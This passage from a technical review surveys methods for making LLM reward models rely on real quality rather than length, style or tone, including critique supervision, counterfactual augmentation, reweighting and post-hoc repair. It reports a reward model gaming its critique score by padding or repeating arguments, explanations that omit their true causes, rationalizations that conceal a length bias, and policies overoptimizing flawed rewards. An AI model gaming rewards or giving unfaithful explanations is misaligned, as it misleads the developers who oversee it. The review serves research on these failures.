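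Binghai Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. The best scored only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy on verdicts. The choice of model for the matching step hardly affected the scores. On 207 creative-writing comparisons from different annotators, the models ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.85). Wang and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in these results involves pretence.

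The team then trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 with a reward that multiplies the verdict's score (1 or 0) by the average precision of the reasons:

AP = Σ_k P@k · I(k) / (number of human reasons)

I(k) is 1 if the model's k-th reason matches a human one, and P@k is the share of its first k reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the model's first and third reasons match, AP is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Moving the second match up one place would raise AP to 0.50, so the model scores higher when it puts the important reasons first.

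Verdict-only training lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas the combined reward raised it to 0.37, even though the verdict reward rose almost identically in both runs. On creative writing, where the model had no training, consistency was 0.24 before training, 0.17 after verdict-only training and 0.25 with the combined reward, so the combined reward mostly prevented a decline there. Verdict-only training also raised the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%, whereas the combined reward cut that share to nearly zero.

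The rise in rationale consistency is unsurprising because the training reward is so similar to the measure. The gains on JudgeBench are more impressive because its labels are based on verifiable correctness rather than taste. Training with the combined reward beat verdict-only training on that benchmark by 9.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model (79.1 against 70.0) and by 6.3 points for the 30-billion-parameter model.

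### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, pass-or-fail version of the same idea. It calls a right verdict spuriously correct if the critique misses the decisive reason in a reference critique. In the paper's example, someone writes that they froze during a presentation. The reward model rightly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but it does so because the sympathetic answer has bullet points.

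The R-Align method gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model judges that the critique agrees with the reference, so a lucky guess gets no reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks. "Right" is the percentage of verdicts that are right, and "spurious" is the percentage of those right verdicts that have wrong reasons.

| Training | HelpSteer3: right | HelpSteer3: spurious | RewardBench 2: right | RewardBench 2: spurious | PPE-Preference: right | PPE-Preference: spurious |
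|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

On HelpSteer3, verdict-only training added 1.4 points of accuracy, but the share of all comparisons that the model got right for the right reason fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, a decline that accuracy alone would not show.

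The effect is less consistent than it appears in the table. For the 8-billion-parameter model, verdict-only training slightly lowered the spurious share on HelpSteer3, from 45.8% to 44.6%, and raised it by one or two points on the other two benchmarks. R-Align reduced the share on all three. Reasoning at length before judging doesn't reliably help either. It lowered the spurious share for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model, but raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2 on every benchmark.

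R-Align improved the critiques much more than the verdicts. Apart from RewardBench 2 at 14 billion parameters, it beat verdict-only training by less than a point of accuracy or not at all. On ordinary test pairs, this pattern could appear whether training changed which features the model used or only what it wrote.

### Stretching a limited supply of human critiques

Few preference datasets include human critiques, and automatic graders judge critiques less accurately without them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound and asked language models to do the same. Without a human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared each critique's core arguments with a human critique, they were right 92% and 86% of the time.

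RM-NLHF gives a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if its critique's F1 score exceeds 0.5. For pairs with no human critique, a second model called MetaRM predicts the bonus. MetaRM has to be updated throughout training, because the critiques change as the reward model improves and a frozen MetaRM grows less accurate. Training without MetaRM and giving the bonus only where human critiques existed did worse than training on verdicts alone.

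A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus on about 164,000 comparisons, 36,000 of them with human critiques, averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. The paper's headline average of 64.8% leaves out one of the seven. The model also learned to exploit the scoring. When the score counted only how many human arguments a critique covered, the model wrote far too many arguments. When the score was F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same argument, and the team had to instruct the grader to check for repetition.

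### EnGRICH step by step

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a yes-or-no bonus. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, tries to keep the content. Its training set has 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 with human critiques and 48,000 have labels only. Training works as follows:

1. A large language model turns each human critique into a rubric, a short list of specific claims such as "Response B's multiplication result is wrong".
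2. A rubric generator learns to write these rubrics from the prompt and the two answers, without seeing the critique or the label.
3. A verifier learns to mark how a critique handles each claim in a rubric: "match" if it makes the point correctly, "missing" if it omits the point or covers only part of it, and "incorrect" if it contradicts the point.
4. The reward model writes eight assessments of each comparison. The generator writes a rubric, the verifier checks the critiques against it, and the marks become part of the reward.
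5. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the reward model sees the rubric and the marks for one of its critiques and tries again. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the failed attempt.
6. The rubric generator keeps learning alongside the reward model. It earns more when its rubrics give higher scores to critiques that led to right verdicts. Where human critiques exist, its rubrics should also rank the critiques as the human-derived rubric does.

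The finished reward model works alone, so the rubrics are privileged information.

With m matching claims, u missing and e incorrect, the critique's score is:

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a rubric has five claims and a critique gets three right, omits one and contradicts one, the critique's precision is 3/4, because precision counts the contradicted claim but not the omitted one. Its recall is 3/5. Keypoint-F1 is therefore 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half this score, or 1.33 here, and a wrong verdict earns 0 regardless of the critique.

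A lucky guess with a worthless critique still earns a reward of 1 out of a possible 1.5, which is much more lenient than R-Align. But GRPO compares assessments within a group, so when all eight verdicts are right, only the critiques can make their rewards differ. Rewarding verdicts alone would give no training signal in that case.

The team also reran the earlier methods on the same two language models. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

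| Training | Comparisons used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Plain imitation of the human critiques and verdicts lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 1.5 points, mostly because its RewardBench 2 score fell from 52.3 to 46.2, but it raised Gemma's average by 2.1 points. Human notes are often terse, which was also a problem in *MM-RLHF*, and a small model that learns to write terse notes may lose some of the benefit of working through an answer. The experiments didn't test this explanation for Qwen3-4B's drop.

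The reward for rationale consistency matched verdict-only training on Qwen3-4B with a fifth of the comparisons and came close on Gemma. The speed-up view predicts this, but the two training sets also differ in subject matter. RM-NLHF scored 0.3 points above verdict-only training on one model and 0.2 below it on the other, a much smaller benefit than its developers reported. These results come from a rival team's rerun with smaller updates to the model, so they aren't a definitive replication, but the advantage of the earlier methods seems to depend on the set-up.

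The ablations show where EnGRICH's advantage comes from. The last column gives the percentage of Qwen3-4B's correct verdicts that came with flawed critiques, using the same F1 threshold as before.

| Version | Qwen3-4B average | Gemma3-12B average | Flawed critiques (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 | 28.1 |
| No reward for critiques | 66.9 | 68.2 | 34.2 |
| No second attempts | 68.3 | 69.3 | 30.5 |
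| Rubric generator frozen after step 2 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 |
| Critique supervision only where human critiques exist | 67.2 | 67.4 | 32.7 |

Freezing the rubric generator reduced accuracy the most. With a generator trained only on human critiques, Qwen3-4B did barely better than with verdict-only training, and Gemma did slightly worse. Most of the gain therefore required training the generator further, and four fifths of that training used comparisons that had labels but no human reasons. The generator may have needed this training to apply human criteria to mathematics, code and safety. Or it may have learned to write claims that point to the winner, in which case the critique score would partly duplicate the label. Accuracy and critique quality both rose as the team increased the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 labels. This favours the first explanation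 but does not exclude the second.

### Whether the verdict depends on the critique

Even with the full method, more than a quarter of Qwen3-4B's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. If none had, that still would not prove that the verdicts were based on the critiques. The critique comes before the verdict and can influence it, but the model can still read both answers when it picks a letter, and these rewards don't require it to base its choice on the critique.

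When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning, which suggests that a model can reach its verdict without relying on its critique. Multiplying the rewards for the reasons and the verdict fixes this inconsistency, since both must now be right, but a model could still meet that requirement by learning to write critiques and reach verdicts as two separate skills.

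One could easily test whether the verdict depends on the critique by replacing the critique in a finished assessment with an equally fluent one that favours the other answer, then having the model write the verdict again. If the verdict rarely changed, the critique would have little effect on it. The main experiments in these four papers compare critiques with references and do not make this substitution. Older designs offer more direct evidence, such as the drop in accuracy when Ye and colleagues' reward models were given a weak critic's text.

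The changes in wording are ambiguous for the same reason. Reasons that mention only style became more common under verdict-only training and rarer with supervised reasons. The model may have stopped relying on style or only stopped mentioning it. A reward that penalises "B is better because it is more detailed" encourages either change. A critique is at least as easy to change in isolation as the guided attention layer in the film-review experiments. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised this risk when it suggested that developers would have to train reward models to represent their criteria in short natural-language expressions "without producing rationalizations".

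A swapped test would tell us more than any analysis of wording. RM-Bench is the closest to one in these papers. Each of its 1,327 examples has a correct and an incorrect answer, both written in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). Of the nine possible pairings, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in three, the right answer does in three, and the styles match in three. A model that scored answers only on how elaborate their style was would get the first three wrong, the next three right and half of the rest, scoring 50% overall.

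Both *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and *EnGRICH* report only averages over RM-Bench's nine pairings, which can hide a change in reliance. A model that scored 95%, 80% and 50% on the three kinds of pairing would have the same average as one that scored 75% on each. The reported averages are mildly discouraging. If supervised critiques mainly made models rely less on length and formatting, the gains should be especially clear on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-4B, EnGRICH beat verdict-only training by only 1.3 points on RM-Bench (75.1 against 73.8), its smallest advantage on any benchmark, compared with 6.4 points on a test of agreement with human preferences. The models trained on rationale consistency gained 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench, much less than on JudgeBench. More encouragingly, the larger of those models gained 6.2 points on RM-Bench's chat questions, more than in any other category. The results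 by style should be easy to produce from predictions the teams already have.

All four teams also report better policies when they use these models as rewards, which is a separate kind of evidence.

### Whether the reference reasons are the real ones

These methods treat the human or machine reference as the right reason, but psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose what they choose. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes handed them the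 rejected face and asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In many of the other cases they gave reasons, some of which cited features that only the rejected face had.

The psychology findings come from quick judgments between similar options. When an annotator writes that an answer's multiplication is wrong, the claim can be checked, and the error probably affected their choice. The findings are more worrying when two fluent answers are close in quality, because length, order or confidence could decide the choice without being mentioned in the comment.

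Processing moves the references further from what annotators thought. The instructions for splitting up HelpSteer3's reasons are to keep only specific problems and discard subjective remarks. In one published example, a user asked whether Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised her ministers. An annotator preferred the second answer partly "because it's less subjective", and GPT-5 dropped that remark as a subjective evaluation. The resulting list of the best-documented faults in the two answers may well be a better guide to quality than the annotator's actual motives. But a low score for rationale consistency doesn't prove a model's reasons are bad, because the model may have found a real fault that no annotator wrote down. The top score of 0.4 would also be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how well different annotators' points match.

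Reference critiques written by a model can defend labels that the model disagrees with. For HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro merge several annotators' comments into one critique. For the other two benchmarks and most of their training data, they showed Gemini the label and told it to explain why the winning answer was better, using tone, brevity or formatting if it found no material difference. When Gemini judged the PPE-Preference pairs itself, it agreed with the label only 62.7% of the time, so its reference critiques for more than a third of those pairs supported a verdict it would not have reached alone.

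Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but argue that the problem is mostly theoretical because the strongest models rarely disagree with the references. The low rates are partly circular, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded the critiques. Its own spurious share was 1.6% on PPE-Preference and 1.7% on RewardBench 2, where it wrote the references from labels, and 5.6% on HelpSteer3, where it worked from human comments. Estimates also vary with the method. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, R-Align's grader found wrong reasons behind 12% of right verdicts, while the F1 comparison with human critiques found them behind 26%. The team's grader agreed well with people on 53 examples, but that check tested whether it could match a critique to a reference, not whether the reference was true.

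A language model's explanation can omit what caused its answer even when the model isn't asked to defend a fixed verdict. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave language models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a fluent reference critique can still leave out what produced the choice it explains.

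Wrong reference critiques do the most harm when the label is also wrong. Suppose an annotator chose a padded version of answer B in the wine-stain example because it was longer, but wrote that it was "more thorough". A reward model that identifies the padding and picks A gets no reward, because all of these methods reward critiques only when the verdict matches the label. To get the full reward, it must choose the padded answer and describe it as thorough. For that comparison, supervising the critique trains the model to present a preference for length as a preference for thoroughness, and a developer checking the critiques for length bias will find no sign of it. Developers can test an annotator's stated reason by fixing the fault it names, or by cutting the padding, and asking the annotator to choose again.

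## Whether altered comparisons work better than explanations

Developers can turn an annotator's reason into new comparisons by editing written answers, much as *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* did by swapping the features of mushrooms. If an annotator says that accuracy matters and tone doesn't, developers can leave that statement out of the reward model's input and instead add two pairs of answers to its training data. One pair differs only in accuracy, with the more accurate answer marked as better, and the other differs only in tone and is marked as a tie.

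In the wine-stain example, an editor changes only answer A's warning about the dryer, turning it into a claim that the dryer will remove any remaining stain. A should beat this version. The editor then writes a second version that gives the same advice as A but opens with "Great question!" and sounds more confident. This second version should tie with A.

Suppose the reward model currently gives 0.5 points for accuracy and 1.5 for a confident tone. If the winners in the original data were always both more accurate and more confident, the gap is 2 in every pair and nothing looks wrong. On the accuracy pair the gap is only 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.47. For a tie, the loss averages the losses for the two possible verdicts, where Δ is the gap between the scores:

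Tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The tie loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69. On the tone pair, Δ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.95. Training therefore raises the weight on accuracy and lowers the weight on tone. For small gaps the tie loss is about 0.69 + Δ²/8, so a tied pair has the same effect as the penalty λb² in the two-feature example but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

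### How CROME turns a rubric into pairs

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, replaces the annotator and the editor with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. It works as follows:

1. Gemini reads a question and its two answers, and names five attributes that matter for this question, with weights that add up to 1.
2. For each attribute, it lists concrete things that would raise or lower it.
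3. It rewrites the losing answer five times, improving one attribute each time, and the winning answer five times, worsening one attribute each time. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the winner. These are the "causal augmentations".
4. A further prompt checks that each rewrite changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
5. For the "neutral augmentations", the developers put two answers to one question under an unrelated question and record a tie.
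6. They keep a new pair only if a reward model trained on the original data misses the target probability by more than 0.2.

A tie passes the last step only if the first reward model gives one of the two irrelevant answers more than a 70% chance of winning. The filter therefore selects ties in which that model prefers one answer for something other than relevance. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original set of 60,000 comparisons.

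In a published example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. Gemini's rubric gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. Format and conciseness are standard examples of spurious features, but here they count as core features, which is reasonable when the user has asked for a table. To make the winning answer less accurate, Gemini replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter.

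Two other edits in the example passed the check even though they changed more than they should have. To reduce clarity, Gemini deleted the explanations of how each cause warms the planet, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. To reduce conciseness, it added that once trees are gone sunlight is "reflected back, causing warming", when reflecting sunlight actually cools the planet.

Adding a third feature to the earlier example shows why such slips matter. Let a, b and d be the weights on thoroughness, length and confident tone, and suppose that all three features agree in every original pair, so the labels require only that a + b + d = 2. Training from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.67. If the same annotators judge new pairs that differ only in thoroughness, the new labels require a = 2. The smallest weights that fit both sets of pairs have b = d = 0, so the model stops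 relying on length and tone even though nobody named either as spurious. But if every edit for thoroughness also lengthens the answer, the new pairs require only that a + b = 2. The weight on tone still falls to 0, but the weight on length rises to 1.

The CROME paper proves that, in an idealised model, the number of edited examples needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. With five core features, going from 10 to 1,000 spurious features requires about 2.5 times as many examples. However, the proof assumes that editing a core feature leaves every spurious feature unchanged. This often isn't true, which is why CROME includes the ties under unrelated questions.

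### Mixing answers without giving any reasons

A method that uses explanations should have to beat methods that change the comparisons without them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, made new comparisons by shuffling answers between questions. They combined each question's own two answers with the four answers to two other random questions. An answer written for the question beats one written for another question, and two answers written for other questions tie. This gives 14 new comparisons for each original one. The team sampled half of the new comparisons and applied a filter like CROME's, ending with 2.4 million comparisons, up from 700,000.

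In the original data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. In the new pairs, an answer to the right question wins whatever its length, so length no longer predicts the winner. The same applies to bullet points, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the question, and nobody has to list these features. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. It rose most on the hard chat pairs, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

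Liu and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning answers. When the reward models later chose among several answers, the model trained on mixed data picked answers with that opening less often than the ordinary model did.

The team's proof that mixing removes the effect of such artifacts assumes they are independent of the question. But a neural network could score all off-topic answers equally and still reward length among the on-topic ones. Such a model would get every new comparison right. CROME's ties allow the same behavior, and its developers describe them as teaching the model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. A tie between two relevant answers with different tones, like the wine-stain pair, would rule this out.

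### CROME against the control

CROME's developers trained both methods on the same original comparisons, with training sets of similar size. They tested scalar models and pairwise models, which read both answers together and pick one. The figures are accuracies for models built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, averaged over three runs on RewardBench. The training data came from UltraFeedback, so the UltraFeedback column shows ordinary held-out accuracy.

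| Type of model | Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Labels only | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise | CROME | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |
| Scalar | Labels only | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scalar | RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scalar | CROME | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

The reWordBench test alters RewardBench's questions and answers in ways that should not change which answer a reward model prefers. Some changes paraphrase the text or put spaces around punctuation, and others add comments such as "# bad" after each line of the better program. CROME's pairwise model did best on 21 of 23 such changes.

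This model led on altered inputs even though its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower than that of the other models, so its lead doesn't come from having learned the task better overall. Turning reasons into pairs would produce this pattern if it changes which features a model uses.

Some of CROME's lead over RRM comes from Gemini, whose rewrites and labels pass on some of its considerable knowledge of what is harmful and what is mathematically correct. CROME's pairwise model scored 12.4 points higher than RRM on safety and 7.1 higher on reasoning, but only 1.3 higher on the hard chat pairs, where the scalar version scored 3.3 lower than RRM. When the developers replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B, the pairwise model's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. The developers take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than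 exploit the editor's knowledge. That seems fair, but the editor's quality clearly matters a lot. CROME's accuracy also dropped by 19.8% between RewardBench and reWordBench, against 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage on altered inputs is also present on unaltered ones.

Every version with some kind of tie beat the version with causal augmentations alone. One possible reason is that ties prevent overcorrection. In the three-feature example, annotators choose the more thorough answer 88% of the time, but CROME labels its edited pairs as if the preference were certain. Training on those pairs would keep raising a, and the original pairs would then push b + d below zero to hold the total at 2, so the model would start to penalise length and confidence.

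Ties under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's original style, similar to the tone pair in the wine-stain example.

### Reweighting comparisons and decoding the question

*DynaCF*, from June 2026, edits answers but never trains on the edited versions. Simple rules strip the winning answer of surface features such as formatting, verbosity and stock phrases. During training, the current reward model scores the stripped version, and the method measures how far the gap to the losing answer moves. The comparison then receives the weight:

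w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the ranking flips. If stripping the answer reduces the gap from 0.8 to 0.3, s is 0.5 and the comparison counts half as much. If the gap falls to −0.2, the comparison counts a tenth as much.

On RM-Bench, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% on pairings where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Where the right answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the first kind of pairing and stayed at about 90% on the second. This breakdown is good evidence that the models relied less on style, and the studies of supervised critiques did not report it. The result is modest, though, since guessing would achieve 50%.

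Computing the weights once, before training, lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.0% to 66.4%, because an untrained reward model has not yet developed the shortcuts that the weights are meant to detect. Updating the weights throughout training raised accuracy to 73.1%. The team did not compare *DynaCF* with CROME or RRM.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (April 2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measured how well a question can be guessed from its answer. They trained a linear decoder to predict a language model's internal representation of a question from its representation of an answer, using 20,000 questions with four answers each from different sources. The answers to each question share its intent but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style.

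The decoder's error, s, is lower when an answer reflects the question more closely. It enters the training loss with a weight k:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + k(s_w − s_l))

For example, the gap in reward might be 0.8. If the winning answer reflects the question better and the added term is −0.5, the loss is calculated with a gap of 0.3, so training widens the gap more strongly. If the winner reflects the question less well and the term is +0.5, the loss is calculated with a gap of 1.3, and training widens the gap less strongly.

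On 300 answers, the decoder's error was lower for the original than for a padded or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. Its error separated winning from losing answers no better than chance, so the decoder is not simply a second source of preference labels. With 70,000 comparisons and a 9-billion-parameter model, overall RewardBench accuracy was 83.2% with labels alone, 85.9% with RRM and 86.8% with the decoder. With 2 billion parameters, RRM scored higher than the decoder, 75.5% to 74.5%.

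Lu and colleagues also measured reliance directly. Much as Reber and colleagues did, they lengthened answers, then shortened the results without changing the content. The ordinary reward model ranked the two versions in the same order in about three quarters of the pairs. The model trained with the decoder did so in 48%, which is close to chance.

Both the decoder and RRM reward an answer for addressing the question, which works poorly when the right response is to refuse. In this comparison, the larger model's accuracy on safety was 89.7% with labels alone, 88.2% with the decoder and 81.0% with RRM. RRM's accuracy is probably lower partly because it always ranks an on-topic answer above an off-topic one, even when the on-topic answer helps with something dangerous. Lu and colleagues switch off the decoder's term for the 7% of comparisons where the winner looks most off-topic.

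### Repairing a finished reward model

Developers can also remove a feature after training, if they know which one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four at or near the top of public rankings and an older one based on DeBERTa. They then tried a repair they call mechanistic reward shaping.

| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the repair |
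|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them | Smaller bias |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an expression of doubt | Smaller bias in all five |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2 to 28% with an option's place in a list | Smaller bias in three |
| Sycophancy | The models sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right | No improvement without other costs |
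| Model style | Scores rose or fell with an answer's resemblance to particular language models' writing | No linear repair found |

The developers of the newer models curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, but the models then penalized long answers, ranking some short, wrong answers above long, correct ones. Any method in this section could overcorrect in the same way.

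For the repair, Fein and colleagues collected matched answers, such as a concise and a verbose solution to the same mathematics problem. They averaged the model's final-layer activations for each kind and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction p. They then removed that direction from the activation h of every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

A scalar model usually computes its reward as a weighted sum w · h. In that case, the repair is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w · p)p. The rest of the network still represents length, but the score no longer uses the direction p.

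Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, even though the team had found the length direction using only mathematics problems.

Sycophancy was harder because agreeing with a user is sometimes right. Whenever removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to endorse users' mistakes, it also made something else worse, such as agreeing when users were correct. Removing the directions for stated confidence caused a milder version of the same problem. In one Skywork model, removing them entirely lowered the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13, whereas removing half of each left it unchanged. Fel and colleagues did reduce sycophancy with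 a penalty during training, so a single direction may be more useful while the rest of the network can still adjust.

### Knowledge, unnamed features and cost

The methods differ in what developers must supply and in what happens to spurious features that nobody thought of.

| Method | What developers must know or supply | Reliance on unnamed spurious features | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
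| CROME | A language model that can judge and edit answers | Falls if edits leave the features alone or ties cover them | About 26 calls to a language model per comparison |
| RRM | Nothing about features | Falls if the features matter regardless of the question | Over three times as many training pairs |
| *DynaCF* | Rules for editing surface features | Stays, unless a rule happens to change them | Repeated scoring of edited answers |
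| Intent decoding | Several answers per question | Falls if the features are unrelated to the question | Under an hour of decoder training on one graphics card |
| Repair after training | The feature, and matched examples of it | Stays | A few hundred examples and no retraining |

Naming one spurious feature can make a reward model rely more on another. In the three-feature example, a penalty on length alone sets b to 0, and the weights on thoroughness and tone both rise from 0.67 to 1. Subtracting length after training would leave the weight on tone at 0.67. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove the general version of this last result in *Reward Bias Substitution*, but it holds only on the data used to measure the weights. A policy trained on the corrected reward produces different data and can exploit the features that remain. In one of their experiments, a length penalty made a policy's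 answers shorter but more overconfident.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another feature. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy whenever developers correct one of the three.

Some kinds of explanation are therefore more useful than others. "I ignored the length" helps with one spurious feature and may increase reliance on the rest. "I chose it because it warns about the dryer" names a core feature, and a pair that varies only that warning discourages reliance on every shortcut. An editor has to know the core feature to write such a pair, and an explanation can supply it, so explanations and altered comparisons complement each other here. RRM shows how much can be achieved without knowing the core feature.

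None of these papers compared explanations with extra or altered comparisons using equal resources. CROME and RRM come closest because their training sets were about the same size, but RRM's new pairs require only shuffling and a round of scoring. Based on CROME's published prompts, 60,000 comparisons would take about 1.6 million calls to Gemini. The same number of calls could produce more than 500,000 new comparisons, with two calls to write each pair of answers and one to judge them. Training a reward model on those would show how much of CROME's gain comes from the rubrics and how much from using Gemini.

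The earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of whether reasons given by people are worth the time they take. If giving a reason doubles an annotator's time, as highlighting did in one study, then 1,000 explained comparisons take as long as 2,000 plain ones. In the picking task with coloured cubes, ReCouPLe did better on swapped pairs with 1,000 explained comparisons than labels alone did with 2,000, so by this estimate the reasons were worth the extra time. But those experiments didn't test an easier option, which was to recolour the cubes in some of the training scenes so that labels alone could separate size from colour.

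## Whether the gains survive when a policy is trained against the reward model

In a swapped test, researchers choose the answers before the reward model scores them. But a policy in training writes its own answers, and each update moves it towards whatever still raises the score. So a reward model can rank every test pair correctly and a policy can still exploit it, as in the two-feature example.

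### What selection does with a leftover bias

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as q + bs, where q is true quality, s is a spurious feature such as a confident tone, and b is the model's reliance on s. Let q and s be independent standard normal variables across a language model's answers to a prompt. Given two random answers, the reward model picks the better one with probability ½ + arctan(1/b)/π, which is 85% for b = 0.5 and 97% for b = 0.1.

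Now the system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The best of 16 has an expected score 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Writing m for that number, the expected quality and tone of the winner are:

E[q] = m / √(1 + b²), and E[s] = bm / √(1 + b²)

With b = 0.5, the winner's tone drifts upwards by 0.79 and its quality rises by 1.58. With b = 0.1, the drift is only 0.18 and quality rises by 1.76. Drawing 1,000 answers raises m to 3.24, which nearly doubles both the drift and the gain in quality. In this version of the example, selection never lowers expected quality, however many answers the system draws.

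This changes if s has heavy tails, for example if it follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its standard deviation at 1. About one answer in 600 then has an s more than 5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in 3.5 million under the normal distribution. The largest s among n answers grows roughly as the cube root of n, while the largest q grows only about as fast as √(2 log n).

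With 1,000 answers and b = 0.5, the largest s is about 6 and adds 3 points to the score, similar to the 3.2 points from the largest q. With a million answers, the largest s is about 60 and adds 30 points, while the largest q is still below 5. The highest-scoring answer then almost certainly has an extreme s, and because s is independent of q, that answer's expected quality is close to average. Quality therefore rises with n at first and then falls back. Lower reliance on s delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. With b = 0.1, s overtakes q at roughly half a million answers, instead of between one and two thousand.

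*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this failure in general. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. It also shows that the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, does not fix the problem. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million probability under the original policy and a score 1,000 points too high. Raising its probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average score but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence, so the penalty barely discourages it.

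### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall directly. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. At every stage they could check the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

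Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β would double the d at which quality starts to fall. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher score from the smaller reward model at a given divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones and overoptimized by about the same amount.

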